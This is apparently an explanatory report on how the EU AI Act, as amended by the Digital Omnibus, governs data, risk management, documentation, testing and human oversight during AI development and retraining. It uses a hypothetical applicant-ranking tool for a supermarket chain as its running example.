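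The Act sets no numerical threshold for when data are "sufficiently" representative. A standard could supply a method. James Davenport, who convenes a working group in JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the Act's European standards, presented on the data article in June 2025. Until a data standard is published, the firm must decide for itself whether its data are representative enough and defend that decision later.

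### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A firm can't check whether a model treats a group worse unless it knows who belongs to the group. This is simple for age and sex, which data protection law doesn't put among its special categories. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and firms generally may not process such data without a specific exception. For example, a firm needs an exception to check whether its model scores people with disabilities lower.

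The original Act provided an exception in Article 10(5). The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a, which appears in the reprint of the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems may still process special-category data only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10, and six conditions apply:

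- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the firm limits reuse technically and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the firm documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
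- its processing records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

Somebody must therefore decide whether an alternative would work and write down the reasons. The people with access must keep the data confidential, but the conditions give them no authority over training. The ban on access by other parties may make supervision harder, since it seems to stop the firm from giving the sensitive records to an outside auditor, though the firm could still show the auditor the resulting figures.

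The Omnibus mainly changed who may rely on the exception. It now extends to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The supermarket chain could use the exception to check the rankings of disabled applicants if it met the same conditions, but the extension doesn't oblige it to check. EU lawmakers explain in a recital that what deployers do can also cause biases. They also wanted providers to be able to prepare lawfully for the high-risk duties, so the exception is available before those duties apply.

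### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. After release, it must update this evaluation with what it learns from monitoring. Article 9 covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

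The firm must first eliminate or reduce risks such as the gap penalty through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it must then add controls where appropriate and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if repairing the labels is technically feasible, the firm can't simply warn recruiters instead.

Somebody must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Article 9 does not specify who decides or what level of risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, goes a little further. It would require providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, though it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its headings include management responsibilities, a policy for setting the criteria and the competence of personnel. The firm's managers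 would in effect set the criteria for their own product. This is normal in product safety law, because makers know their products best, but the managers may have a conflict of interest if they have also promised the chain a delivery date.

The testing rules limit this freedom. The firm must test at suitable points during development, and always before release, against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. It might decide in January that applicants over 55 must reach the top tenth at no less than four fifths of the rate for younger applicants. If tests in June show a rate only half that of younger applicants, the firm can't then decide that half is enough. But the Act doesn't rule out setting a lower threshold in January.

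Under Article 9, the decisive check therefore comes at release, because the firm can't lawfully sell a tool that fails the requirements. The article doesn't give anyone authority to interrupt the work before then, so after a failed test the engineers could immediately start another training run on the same labels.

### Errors, feedback loops and tampering

Article 15 requires the system itself to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The firm has to choose accuracy measures and declare the results in the instructions for use. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the shortage of older applicants. If the model ranks the 49,000 younger applicants well, even terrible results for the 1,000 older ones would barely change the average.

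The article also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The chain's recruiters tend to invite people near the top of the list. If the firm then uses those invitations as new labels, the candidates the model ranked highly will tend to be labelled as good. Article 15 deals with loops in systems that continue to learn after release, which may not include a tool that engineers retrain by hand every few months. The bias examination in Article 10 would still cover the loop, because it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs.

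Data poisoning means tampering with training data to manipulate the model. For example, a recruitment agency with access to one client's records might mark all its own candidates as invited. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. A data engineer could compare invitation rates by agency and investigate any that looked implausible. If she found tampering, it would be sensible to keep those records out of training until somebody had checked them. The firm must be able to respond, but Article 15 doesn't require it to give her, or anyone else in particular, the authority to delay the training run.

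### The written record

Article 11 requires the firm to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, and it gives the most detailed picture in the Act of what people do during development. The firm must describe:

- the steps it took to develop the system, including any use of pre-trained systems or outside tools;
- the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and what the system optimises for;
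- the training methods and data sets, including where the data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the human oversight measures that the system needs under Article 14;
- the validation and testing procedures, the data and metrics used, and any potentially discriminatory effects.

The entry on what the system optimises for is relevant to the label fault because the firm must record that the tool predicts invitations. The entry on oversight measures requires someone to assess, before release, what a recruiter will need in order to understand the ranking and intervene, but it does not cover supervision of the labelling.

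Annex IV also requires test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. This is the most personal duty in the development rules, since a named individual vouches for a result. Having to sign can make people careful, but the signature comes after the test, and a tester who truthfully signs a report of poor results has complied with the annex even if managers then ignore the report. There is no matching signature requirement for the data. The firm must describe its labelling procedure, but it doesn't have to record who the labellers were or how often they disagreed.

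Smaller companies can supply all this on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. The Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The software firm may well qualify, and how much it would then write about its labels depends on the form.

When a market surveillance authority investigates a released tool, Article 74 requires the provider to give the authority access to the training, validation and testing data as well as the documents. An inspector could therefore count the rejected applicants with employment gaps, which the chain's recruiter cannot do.

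### Who answers for the work

Article 17 comes closest to assigning people to data curation and training. The firm must have a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, in the newsletter adamleonsmith, lists what the system covers, including design control, quality control during development, and tests before, during and after development. The system also covers every data operation before release, from collection and labelling to filtering and storage. The firm also needs an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all of these.

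The firm must therefore make somebody responsible for labelling and record who it is. If someone discovers the gap penalty after release, an inspector can then find out whose job it was to look for it. Punzi and colleagues likewise treat meeting the technical requirements as only a first level of conformity, since full compliance also depends on organisational procedures suited to the sector.

A firm could comply on paper without giving the person responsible for labelling the authority to stop it. For example, the head of data could be accountable for label quality but still need the chief executive's permission to delay training by a week.

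The standard for Article 17 may narrow the difference. The October 2025 draft of *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has one clause on "Roles, responsibility, and authorities" and others on competence, data management and verification. The word "authorities" goes beyond the text of Article 17. A firm could use the clause to let its head of data delay a training run, though the heading alone doesn't require it to.

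The draft also defines quality narrowly, as meeting the regulatory requirements. adamleonsmith remarks that this surprises many people who don't know regulatory quality systems. The firm's auditors would check compliance with the Act rather than whether the tool finds good shop assistants. For risks to fundamental rights, verification can include consulting people the system might affect, or a review by independent experts from several fields. An organisation for older workers could spot the missing applicants quickly, but the draft makes such consultation optional.

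Under the Act as amended, the effort must be proportionate to the provider's size, and small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may simplify certain elements. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements these are. If they included the accountability framework, a small firm could give only a brief account of who was responsible for the labels.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own conformity. It checks its quality system, examines the documentation and verifies that the development process matched that documentation. No outside body has to review the labels before the chain starts using the tool.

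### Must anyone be able to stop a training run?

The best argument that the Act requires this starts from the words "design control" in Article 17. Quality managers usually take them to include reviews at set stages, where somebody decides whether a project may continue. If a firm reviewed its data before training, somebody could stop the training from going ahead. This reading makes sense as good practice, but Article 17 lets the firm decide what its procedures contain, so it could hold its only real review just before release.

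The wording of other articles also counts against it. Article 26 requires people with competence, training and authority to oversee systems in use, and Article 60 has nearly the same wording for real-world tests. Articles 9, 10, 11, 15 and 17 contain nothing like it. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act, but only after the provider has released it.

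A count of the requirements supports the same conclusion. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters classified each one by whether it mainly addresses an AI-specific risk, prescribes a process or calls for documentation.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
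| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

More than two thirds of the requirements concern processes or documents. Article 9 contains only such requirements, which Schnitzer and colleagues interpret as a deliberate choice to let providers identify the specific risks themselves.

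They also derived 40 sources of risk from the risk-related requirements. Those under Article 10 include inaccurate labels, harmful data bias and insufficiently representative data, and those under Article 15 include feedback loops and data poisoning. The list also includes overseers with too little skill or knowledge and systems that nobody can stop, but both come from Article 14 and concern the system in use. It has no entry for untrained labellers or for a training run that nobody has authority to halt.

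That absence is only moderately strong evidence. The raters were all AI engineers or researchers at one institution, and they agreed least often on which requirements address AI-specific risks. A lawyer might classify some of them differently. Schnitzer and colleagues also call the list a minimum, because Article 9 obliges providers to look for foreseeable risks beyond it. A careful firm could decide that having nobody in charge of training is such a risk. The mapping also predates the Omnibus. Three of its entries, on leakage, misuse and unauthorised access involving sensitive data, come from a paragraph that has since moved to Article 4a.

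Regulatory sandboxes are a partial exception. These are controlled settings where companies can develop, train and test systems under a plan agreed with a public authority. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. The authority supervises the work and can suspend a company's testing or participation if no effective remedy for a risk is available. Article 59 also lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data for certain projects of substantial public interest, such as in health or transport, provided they have monitoring and a way to stop the processing where necessary. This stopping requirement applies to training, but joining a sandbox is voluntary and a commercial hiring tool would hardly qualify under Article 59. The article also requires a mechanism for stopping the processing rather than a designated person.

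For ordinary development, therefore, the Act requires accountable processes but no designated overseer of a training run. A provider may appoint one, and may find it hard to meet Article 10 otherwise, but not having one doesn't in itself break the law. How much good an overseer could do is a separate question, which depends on evidence about people and training runs.

### Trying the tool on real applicants

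Different rules apply when the firm takes the unreleased tool out of the laboratory. For example, it might want to run a three-month trial with real vacancies at the supermarket chain before putting the tool on the market. Article 60 allows this outside a sandbox under certain conditions, two of which resemble human oversight in use.

The firm and the chain must oversee the trial effectively, through people who are suitably qualified in the relevant field and have the capacity, training and authority to do the job. It must also be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the tool's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

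The second condition is hard for a hiring tool to meet. If the tool ranks a good applicant 210th and the chain fills the vacancy, nobody can give that applicant the job afterwards. To keep decisions reversible, the chain would probably have to hold back rejections until a recruiter had read the applications, or run the tool in the background and choose candidates as it did before.

Other conditions involve people outside the two companies. The firm must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The trial can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Applicants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving reasons. After a serious incident, the firm must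 take immediate measures to limit the harm. If it doesn't, it must suspend the trial until it has done so, or end it.

Article 60 lets qualified people halt a trial before the system is released, but this power does not cover the months of labelling and training that came before the trial. An overseer who noticed that hardly anyone over 55 reached the top tenth could stop the trial, but Article 60 gives that person no say over which applications the firm uses to train the next version. The Act makes designated overseers compulsory once a system's outputs can reach real people, which may happen before release.

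The Omnibus extended Article 60, which originally covered such trials only for Annex III systems, to systems in many Annex I products, such as medical devices. For cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of that annex, a new Article 60a lets member states set up their own testing frameworks. These must keep the condition on qualified overseers, but they don't have to keep the condition that outputs be reversible. The lawmakers may have been thinking of cases where the overseer can't reverse an output, such as when a car has already braked.

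## How did EU law come to attach human oversight to use?

The AI Act requires designated overseers only once a system's outputs can reach real people. The rule grew out of a broader idea of human oversight. In 2019, the EU's expert group counted intervention in a system's design as oversight. The European Commission tied the duty to the period of use when it proposed the Act in April 2021, and this did not change during three years of negotiation.

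### The expert group's wider idea

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the term "human oversight" through the EU's early policy documents on AI. The Commission's 2018 strategy didn't yet mention it, but did call for systems whose decisions people could retrace.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out what human oversight means. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines and presented them that April, after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The non-binding guidelines set seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight", and name three ways to provide oversight: a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

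"On the loop" oversight included intervention in the design cycle, so a data engineer at the software firm who sends back mislabelled applications would count as an overseer. An analyst who monitors rejection rates once the supermarket chain is using the tool would also count.

The group did not specify who should intervene in the design, at what point or with what authority. It also put related subjects under other requirements: data quality under privacy and data governance, unfair bias under diversity and non-discrimination, and the auditing of data and design processes under accountability. The Act's division between Article 14 and the articles on data, risk and quality looks much like this arrangement. Griesel and Matschak add that the group saw oversight as one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing could make up for weak supervision, which implies that testing is a substitute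 for oversight rather than a form of it.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a guide on the Polish legal website In Principle, summarises the group's three models but leaves out the design part of "on the loop", describing it only as ongoing monitoring of an automated process.

### What the White Paper kept

In February 2020 the Commission set out its options for a binding law in a White Paper. By then, more than 350 organisations had tested an assessment list that came with the guidelines. A key result of their feedback was that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, according to the White Paper's chapter on regulation (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2020)65*, 2020, reprinted by EU Monitor). This gap helps explain why oversight became a separate legal requirement rather than remaining a general principle.

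The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives four examples of human oversight and describes the list as non-exhaustive:

- a system's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it;
- the output takes effect immediately, but a person can review it afterwards;
- a person monitors the running system and can intervene in real time or switch it off;
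- designers impose operational constraints on the system, for instance so that a driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

The White Paper places operational constraints "in the design phase", but they govern the system's use rather than its development. Designers build the constraint into the car, and it takes effect on the road. The equivalent for the ranking tool might be a rule that it passes any application in a language missing from its training data to a recruiter without scoring it. In one respect the car example goes beyond oversight in use, because nobody has to be watching when the car stops, and a decision that a person made months earlier counts as the oversight.

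The Commission had separated data work from human oversight more than a year before it proposed Article 14. The White Paper lists training data first among its proposed requirements for high-risk systems, and suggests that data sets should cover the relevant scenarios and represent people of different genders and ethnicities. Record-keeping comes second and includes how the developer selected the data, while human oversight is a separate requirement, listed fifth.

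It also justified distributing duties on the ground that each should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, which may be the developer in the development phase and the deployer in the use phase. It observed that some harmful outcomes can't be anticipated at the design phase, because they come from correlations that a system finds in a large data set. That is a good reason to have somebody watch a system in use, although the Commission doesn't link it to oversight. It doesn't count against having somebody watch earlier as well, since many faults, such as a client's habit of rejecting applicants with employment gaps, are visible in the data beforehand.

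Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU policy documents on AI and argued that they ignored earlier research on the shortcomings of human control. Koulu also warned that such policy choices are hard to contest once they define legal rights and obligations. The warning seems fair, since later negotiators argued over who the overseers should be and how well prepared they should be, but took the usefulness of oversight for granted.

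### From the proposal to the final text

Article 14 of the Commission's 2021 proposal already required systems to be designed for oversight in use. The expert group's definition had included intervention in the design cycle as a form of oversight, but the proposal limited oversight to the period of use and treated design as the means of making it possible. The article also left out the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". The proposal moved operational constraints to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide interpretation but create no duties.

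The Council's French and Czech presidencies then each proposed two sets of changes. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament included most of these in its own amendments of June 2023. Its version of Article 14 kept the reference to the period of use and added that overseers should be able to investigate thoroughly after an incident. This would have extended oversight to the time after a system is stopped, but not to its training.

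Griesel and Matschak compare several of the Parliament's other amendments with the provisional agreement of early 2024, from which the final text follows.

| What the Parliament proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Make clear that overseers must be natural persons, not companies | Adopted in Article 14 |
| Add the environment to the interests that oversight protects | Dropped from Article 14 |
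| Oblige providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation bias and confirmation bias | Moved, in weaker form, to a general article on AI literacy |
| Oblige deployers to carry out oversight under Article 14 where they control the system | Replaced by a duty to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |

After the change to the deployer's duty, the Act obliges deployers to assign oversight to suitable people but, as In Principle points out, nowhere says outright that they must oversee the system. The Parliament's wording would have said so. Read literally, Article 26 might only settle who does the job if a deployer decides to have it done. In Principle rejects this reading for good reasons. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures, and Article 27 requires certain deployers to explain how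 they will implement those measures, which presupposes that they must. Still, the supermarket chain's duty to have a recruiter check the rankings rests on inference, even though the law attaches oversight to use.

The level of understanding required of an overseer also changed. Under the proposal, overseers had to fully understand a system's capacities and limitations, while under the final article they must properly understand the relevant ones. This requirement is narrower, but also more realistic about what a recruiter can learn about a model trained on 50,000 applications. Griesel and Matschak consider the proportionality of oversight measures decisive in the negotiations, but doubt that such a flexible rule suits systems that the law already classes as high-risk.

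### What the recitals add

Two recitals use broader language than Article 14. Recital 27, which *In Principle* quotes, restates the expert group's principles. Under that recital, human agency and oversight means that AI systems "are developed and used as a ...", and that people can appropriately control and oversee how the systems function. The recital adds that the principles should, when possible, inform the design and use of AI models.

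In Recital 27, "developed" describes the aim of the work, which is a tool that serves people, rather than a duty to oversee development. The part about control concerns how the tool functions, so a firm could follow the recital by building a tool that recruiters can control.

Recital 73 relates directly to Article 14. In the 2021 proposal, the corresponding sentence said only that people should be able to oversee how systems function. The final version adds that people should be able to ensure that systems "are used as intended and that their impacts are addressed over the system's lifecycle". This is the only place where the negotiators clearly widened the time frame, and they did so for addressing the system's impacts. The ranking tool has no impact on applicants until somebody uses it to rank them, so the recital supports monitoring the tool over months or years, and arguably checking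 it after each retraining. It offers weak support at best for supervising the first round of labelling.

The recital also keeps part of the White Paper's design-phase example. It says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override and should respond to its human operator. The White Paper had treated such constraints as a form of oversight in 2020, but by 2024 they had become a feature that keeps the human overseer in charge.

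### Oversight as a property of a product

The usual explanation for the line is that the Act follows EU product-safety law. Many of the laws in Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices, share a scheme for testing whether a product meets legal requirements, given its intended purpose. The manufacturer designs the product, checks it against the requirements, documents the result and puts it on the market, where authorities can inspect it.

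For example, a toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on. An inspector can check this by examining the toy, without knowing who supervised its production. The manufacturer may also have duties about its process, such as running a quality system, but it organises that process itself.

Article 14 fits this pattern well. A recruiter's ability to override a ranking is a property of the finished tool, so an inspector can test it. The inspector could not tell from the tool whether somebody with authority supervised the labelling, because that is a fact about the firm and could differ between two identical tools. A law built this way would naturally put supervision of development among the maker's process duties, where the Act puts accountability for data and testing.

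The drafting record supports part of this explanation. The White Paper describes placing products on the market as an essential focus of EU product-safety law, and its rule that duties should fall on the best-placed actor leads to separate duties for developers and deployers. But it mentions this focus as a limitation of existing law, in a passage on what might need to change. It doesn't give product safety as a reason for confining human oversight to use, so that link is an inference from the structure of the Act.

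Product law also left lawmakers free to require human oversight during development, for example by a named person with authority to halt training. It often regulates how manufacturers work, and Article 17 already requires quality control during development.

The older idea that a person should make the final decision may better explain why the law attached oversight to use. Griesel and Matschak connect the expert group's approach with Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A 2021 review of the Commission's AI plan similarly argued that a person must always make the final decision in policing, migration and asylum. Oversight understood this way happens during use, because there are no cases to decide while a model is being trained. On this account, product law made the duty a requirement on the maker, and the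 tradition of human review tied it to use. This is also an inference, but it explains why even the expert group, which had no product law to draft, said so little about the design cycle.

### How far "designed and developed" reaches

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined who would oversee what, and when, under the proposal. In short, the final text requires natural persons assigned by the deployer to oversee the system's functioning while it is in use. Enqvist found gaps in the proposal and warned against trusting providers too much with the infrastructure of oversight.

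That danger is real because the provider decides so much in advance. Griesel and Matschak point out that if the software firm chooses poor oversight measures or builds them badly, the recruiter is less able to oversee the system. The firm must give due consideration to the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers, but Griesel and Matschak, citing Enqvist among others, think a reasonable assessment would satisfy this duty without any investigation. On that reading, the firm could assume that recruiters understand probabilities without asking any of them.

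How far Article 14 can address this depends on how the words "designed and developed" are read. On a narrow reading, they cover only the features through which people oversee a system, such as an override button, a warning or a display of reasons. *In Principle* adopts this reading, under which providers have to build systems so that oversight is possible. It treats risk management, quality management and documentation as oversight only in a broader sense, outside Article 14, and notes that the article's duties don't apply to AI models as such.

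On a wider reading, the words also cover choices about the model when oversight would fail without them. Confidence scores are one example. Suppose the ranking tool gives each of 100 applicants a 70% chance of being invited. If recruiters would invite about 70 of them, the score is calibrated, and a recruiter can use it to decide which rankings deserve a second look. If they would invite only 40, the override button doesn't help, because the score misleads the recruiter in the cases where doubt would be useful.

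The firm also has to choose the type of model before training. It might use a points system with a dozen visible factors, which a recruiter can follow from start to finish. Or it might train a large neural network and generate an explanation for each ranking afterwards, which may not reflect how the network arrived at the ranking.

The wording of Article 14 gives the wider reading some support. It requires systems to be open to effective oversight, "including with" suitable interface tools, so the tools are only part of what the provider must get right. Griesel and Matschak argue that although the article refers to the period of use, its technical and organisational measures belong at the design level, before anyone uses the system. Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight also supports the wider reading, since an overseer without adequate knowledge of the situation can't be effective,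 whatever controls the interface has. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research suggesting that people are unreliable overseers, who may lack competence or have harmful incentives. The tool itself has to contribute more when the provider can rely less on the overseer.

There are also reasons to read Article 14 more narrowly. The Act uses the phrase "designed and developed" in its articles on transparency and accuracy too, where it introduces a result that the system must achieve and leaves the method to the provider. Articles 10, 13 and 15 already cover data, transparency and accuracy, so a very broad Article 14 would duplicate them. The overseer's abilities also need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so a firm could argue that a good explanation screen is enough.

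Reading the phrase as requiring a result resolves much of the dispute. The firm may choose its methods, but if recruiters could interpret the rankings correctly only with a particular kind of model, the firm must use that kind. This is a modest form of the wider reading, and it seems the better one. It will rarely dictate how a firm trains its model, because there is often another way to meet the requirement. For instance, engineers can usually improve calibration after training by rescaling the scores against applications they held back from training.

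Even the wider reading governs only what training must produce. It doesn't require anyone to supervise development or have the power to stop it. It also doesn't address the fault in the firm's labels. If past recruiters rejected nearly everyone with an employment gap, a well-calibrated tool will predict those rejections accurately, and an interpretable one will show the recruiter a clear penalty for gaps. The recruiter might then object, which is a gain, but the penalty would still be in the model.

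The choice between the readings is open, since the high-risk duties don't apply yet and there is no case law on Article 14.

### Two standards with different scopes

Standards bodies have drawn the boundary between oversight in development and oversight in use in different places. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, mainly covers measures for people who review or monitor a working system. BSI, the British standards institute, describes the draft in its entry *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are roughly the same parties that Article 14 addresses. The draft treats development as the provider's chance to prepare for oversight in use.

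ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, defines "human oversight" more broadly, as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and it applies to organisations of every type and "throughout the AI system life cycle". Under this standard, a firm could therefore treat decisions about labelling and training as matters for human oversight, much as the expert group's definition allowed in 2019.

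The scope doesn't specify what such oversight would involve. It doesn't mention data curation or training separately, or give anyone the authority to halt them. Because the document is guidance, not a set of requirements, a firm that left its training runs unsupervised would probably not be in breach of it.

ISO/IEC 42105 is also unfinished. National members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025. ISO lists it at stage 50.00, which means that the final draft is registered for formal approval. Publication alone would give it no special status under the AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised European standard. If the software firm followed both documents, the European one could eventually help it show that recruiters can oversee the tool, and the international one might lead it to give someone the authority to halt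 training.

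## What happens when a system is retrained, or built on a general-purpose model?

The AI Act's division between development and use suits a tool that doesn't change after release, but hiring tools usually do change. The software firm retrains its ranking model every few months, and the supermarket chain may want to train it further on its own hiring records. In both cases, development continues while recruiters are using the tool. If the firm built the tool on another company's language model, much of the development was done before the firm started.

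### When a change creates a new system

The Act covers changes after release mainly through the concept of a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check before release that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system counts as new, and Article 43(4) requires another conformity assessment.

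Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the concept comes from EU product-safety law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. A new assessment of the ranking tool could therefore be fairly short if little had changed.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

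- the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones;
- it regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings;
- the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

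None of these cases has a settled answer, and the AI Office is preparing guidelines. Changing the settings is a difficult case because it involves no training but may change who is shortlisted.

Schnurr also includes new human oversight arrangements among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Suppose the firm's instructions call for a second recruiter to read every tenth rejection, and the chain drops this step to save money. The chain would be breaching its duty to follow the instructions, and it might also have modified the system, even though the software hasn't changed.

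### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception clearly covers a system that updates itself from user feedback. It may not cover a tool that engineers retrain by hand, but the result is much the same, because the general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

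Schnurr notes that performance must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, so a plan that only promises to retrain every quarter is not enough. The firm might specify that each retraining will use the same kinds of records from the same countries, and that the model must still meet the four-fifths threshold for applicants over 55. A retrained model that met these conditions could go to customers without a new assessment.

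Somebody has to run these checks before each new version goes live, so a good plan regularly gives someone the chance to block a retrained model. Article 43(4) doesn't specify who that person should be.

Providers can choose how broadly to draw the initial assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice because it determines who has to do later reassessments. A broad assessment takes the firm more work at the start but saves it and its customers work later. The danger is that small changes add up over time. If each retraining lowered the relative rate for older applicants by three percentage points, no single update would look important, but five would widen the gap by fifteen points.

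Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. He warns that defining the term too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants routine changes to stay outside the rules. (Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr is solely responsible for its views.) The periodic check seems worth having for a hiring tool. The firm could run the current and original models on the same held-back applications and compare the results.

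A planned update to one system can make another that depends on it perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system may now receive ratings outside the range on which its maker validated it, and perform worse although nobody has changed it. It is not clear that either system has undergone a substantial modification, so the rule may not trigger a reassessment of the two together.

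Companies also test updates on live users. The firm might send one in ten of the chain's vacancies to a retrained model and compare the shortlists. According to Schnurr, such a test could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. A firm that ranked real applicants this way would be unwise to rely on the Act's exclusion for development, because that exclusion doesn't cover real-world testing.

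### Monitoring that feeds back into development

After a high-risk system is released, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider must use them to evaluate whether the system still complies. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation.

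For the ranking tool, this could make up for some of what recruiters can't see. If the firm gathered overrides from several client companies and found that recruiters kept moving returning parents up the ranking, it would have good evidence of a fault in the model. If the fault meant that the tool no longer complied, the firm would have to correct it, and retraining would be an obvious way to do that.

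Oversight in use can therefore lead to new development work, but that depends on what information the firm receives. Article 72 doesn't require recruiters to record why they overrode a ranking, and without those reasons the firm would have to guess whether a correction reflected a fault in the tool or a manager's preference.

### When the employer does the training

Suppose the chain wants to fine-tune the tool, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. It uses 8,000 of its own past applications. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

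- it puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- it makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The second possibility is the relevant one here. The chain would remain a deployer if the firm had offered fine-tuning as a feature, assessed it in advance and set limits, and the chain stayed within them. It would probably become the provider if the firm had not planned for fine-tuning and the new records changed how the tool ranked women or older people.

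In cases between these, the chain has to test the new version as a provider would to find out whether its changes have affected compliance, and therefore whether it has become a provider.

Becoming the provider would be a large step for a supermarket's personnel department. The main duties that it would take on are:

- managing risks and examining the 8,000 applications for gaps and bias;
- making sure that recruiters can still understand, override and stop the modified tool;
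- writing the technical documentation and running a quality management system;
- carrying out the new conformity assessment and registering the system;
- monitoring the system under Article 72 and correcting it if it doesn't comply.

The chain would also keep its duties as a deployer, so it would both design the oversight and staff it.

The firm would no longer be the provider of the chain's version, but it would remain the provider of the tool its other customers use. It would have to cooperate closely with the chain. Under the Omnibus, this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. The list doesn't expressly include the original training data, and the firm's trade secrets remain protected. The chain could therefore be responsible for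 the model without having seen the 50,000 applications used to train it.

An initial provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That exception hardly fits the ranking tool, because the tool is already high-risk.

Schnurr finds no direct duty for a company to notify the original provider when it modifies a system. The provider might not know that legal responsibility for the modified version has passed to that company, and could send the next routine update as usual.

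### Is an override also a label?

The chain may also want to train the tool on its recruiters' corrections. This is sensible, because an override marks a case where an experienced person thought the model was wrong.

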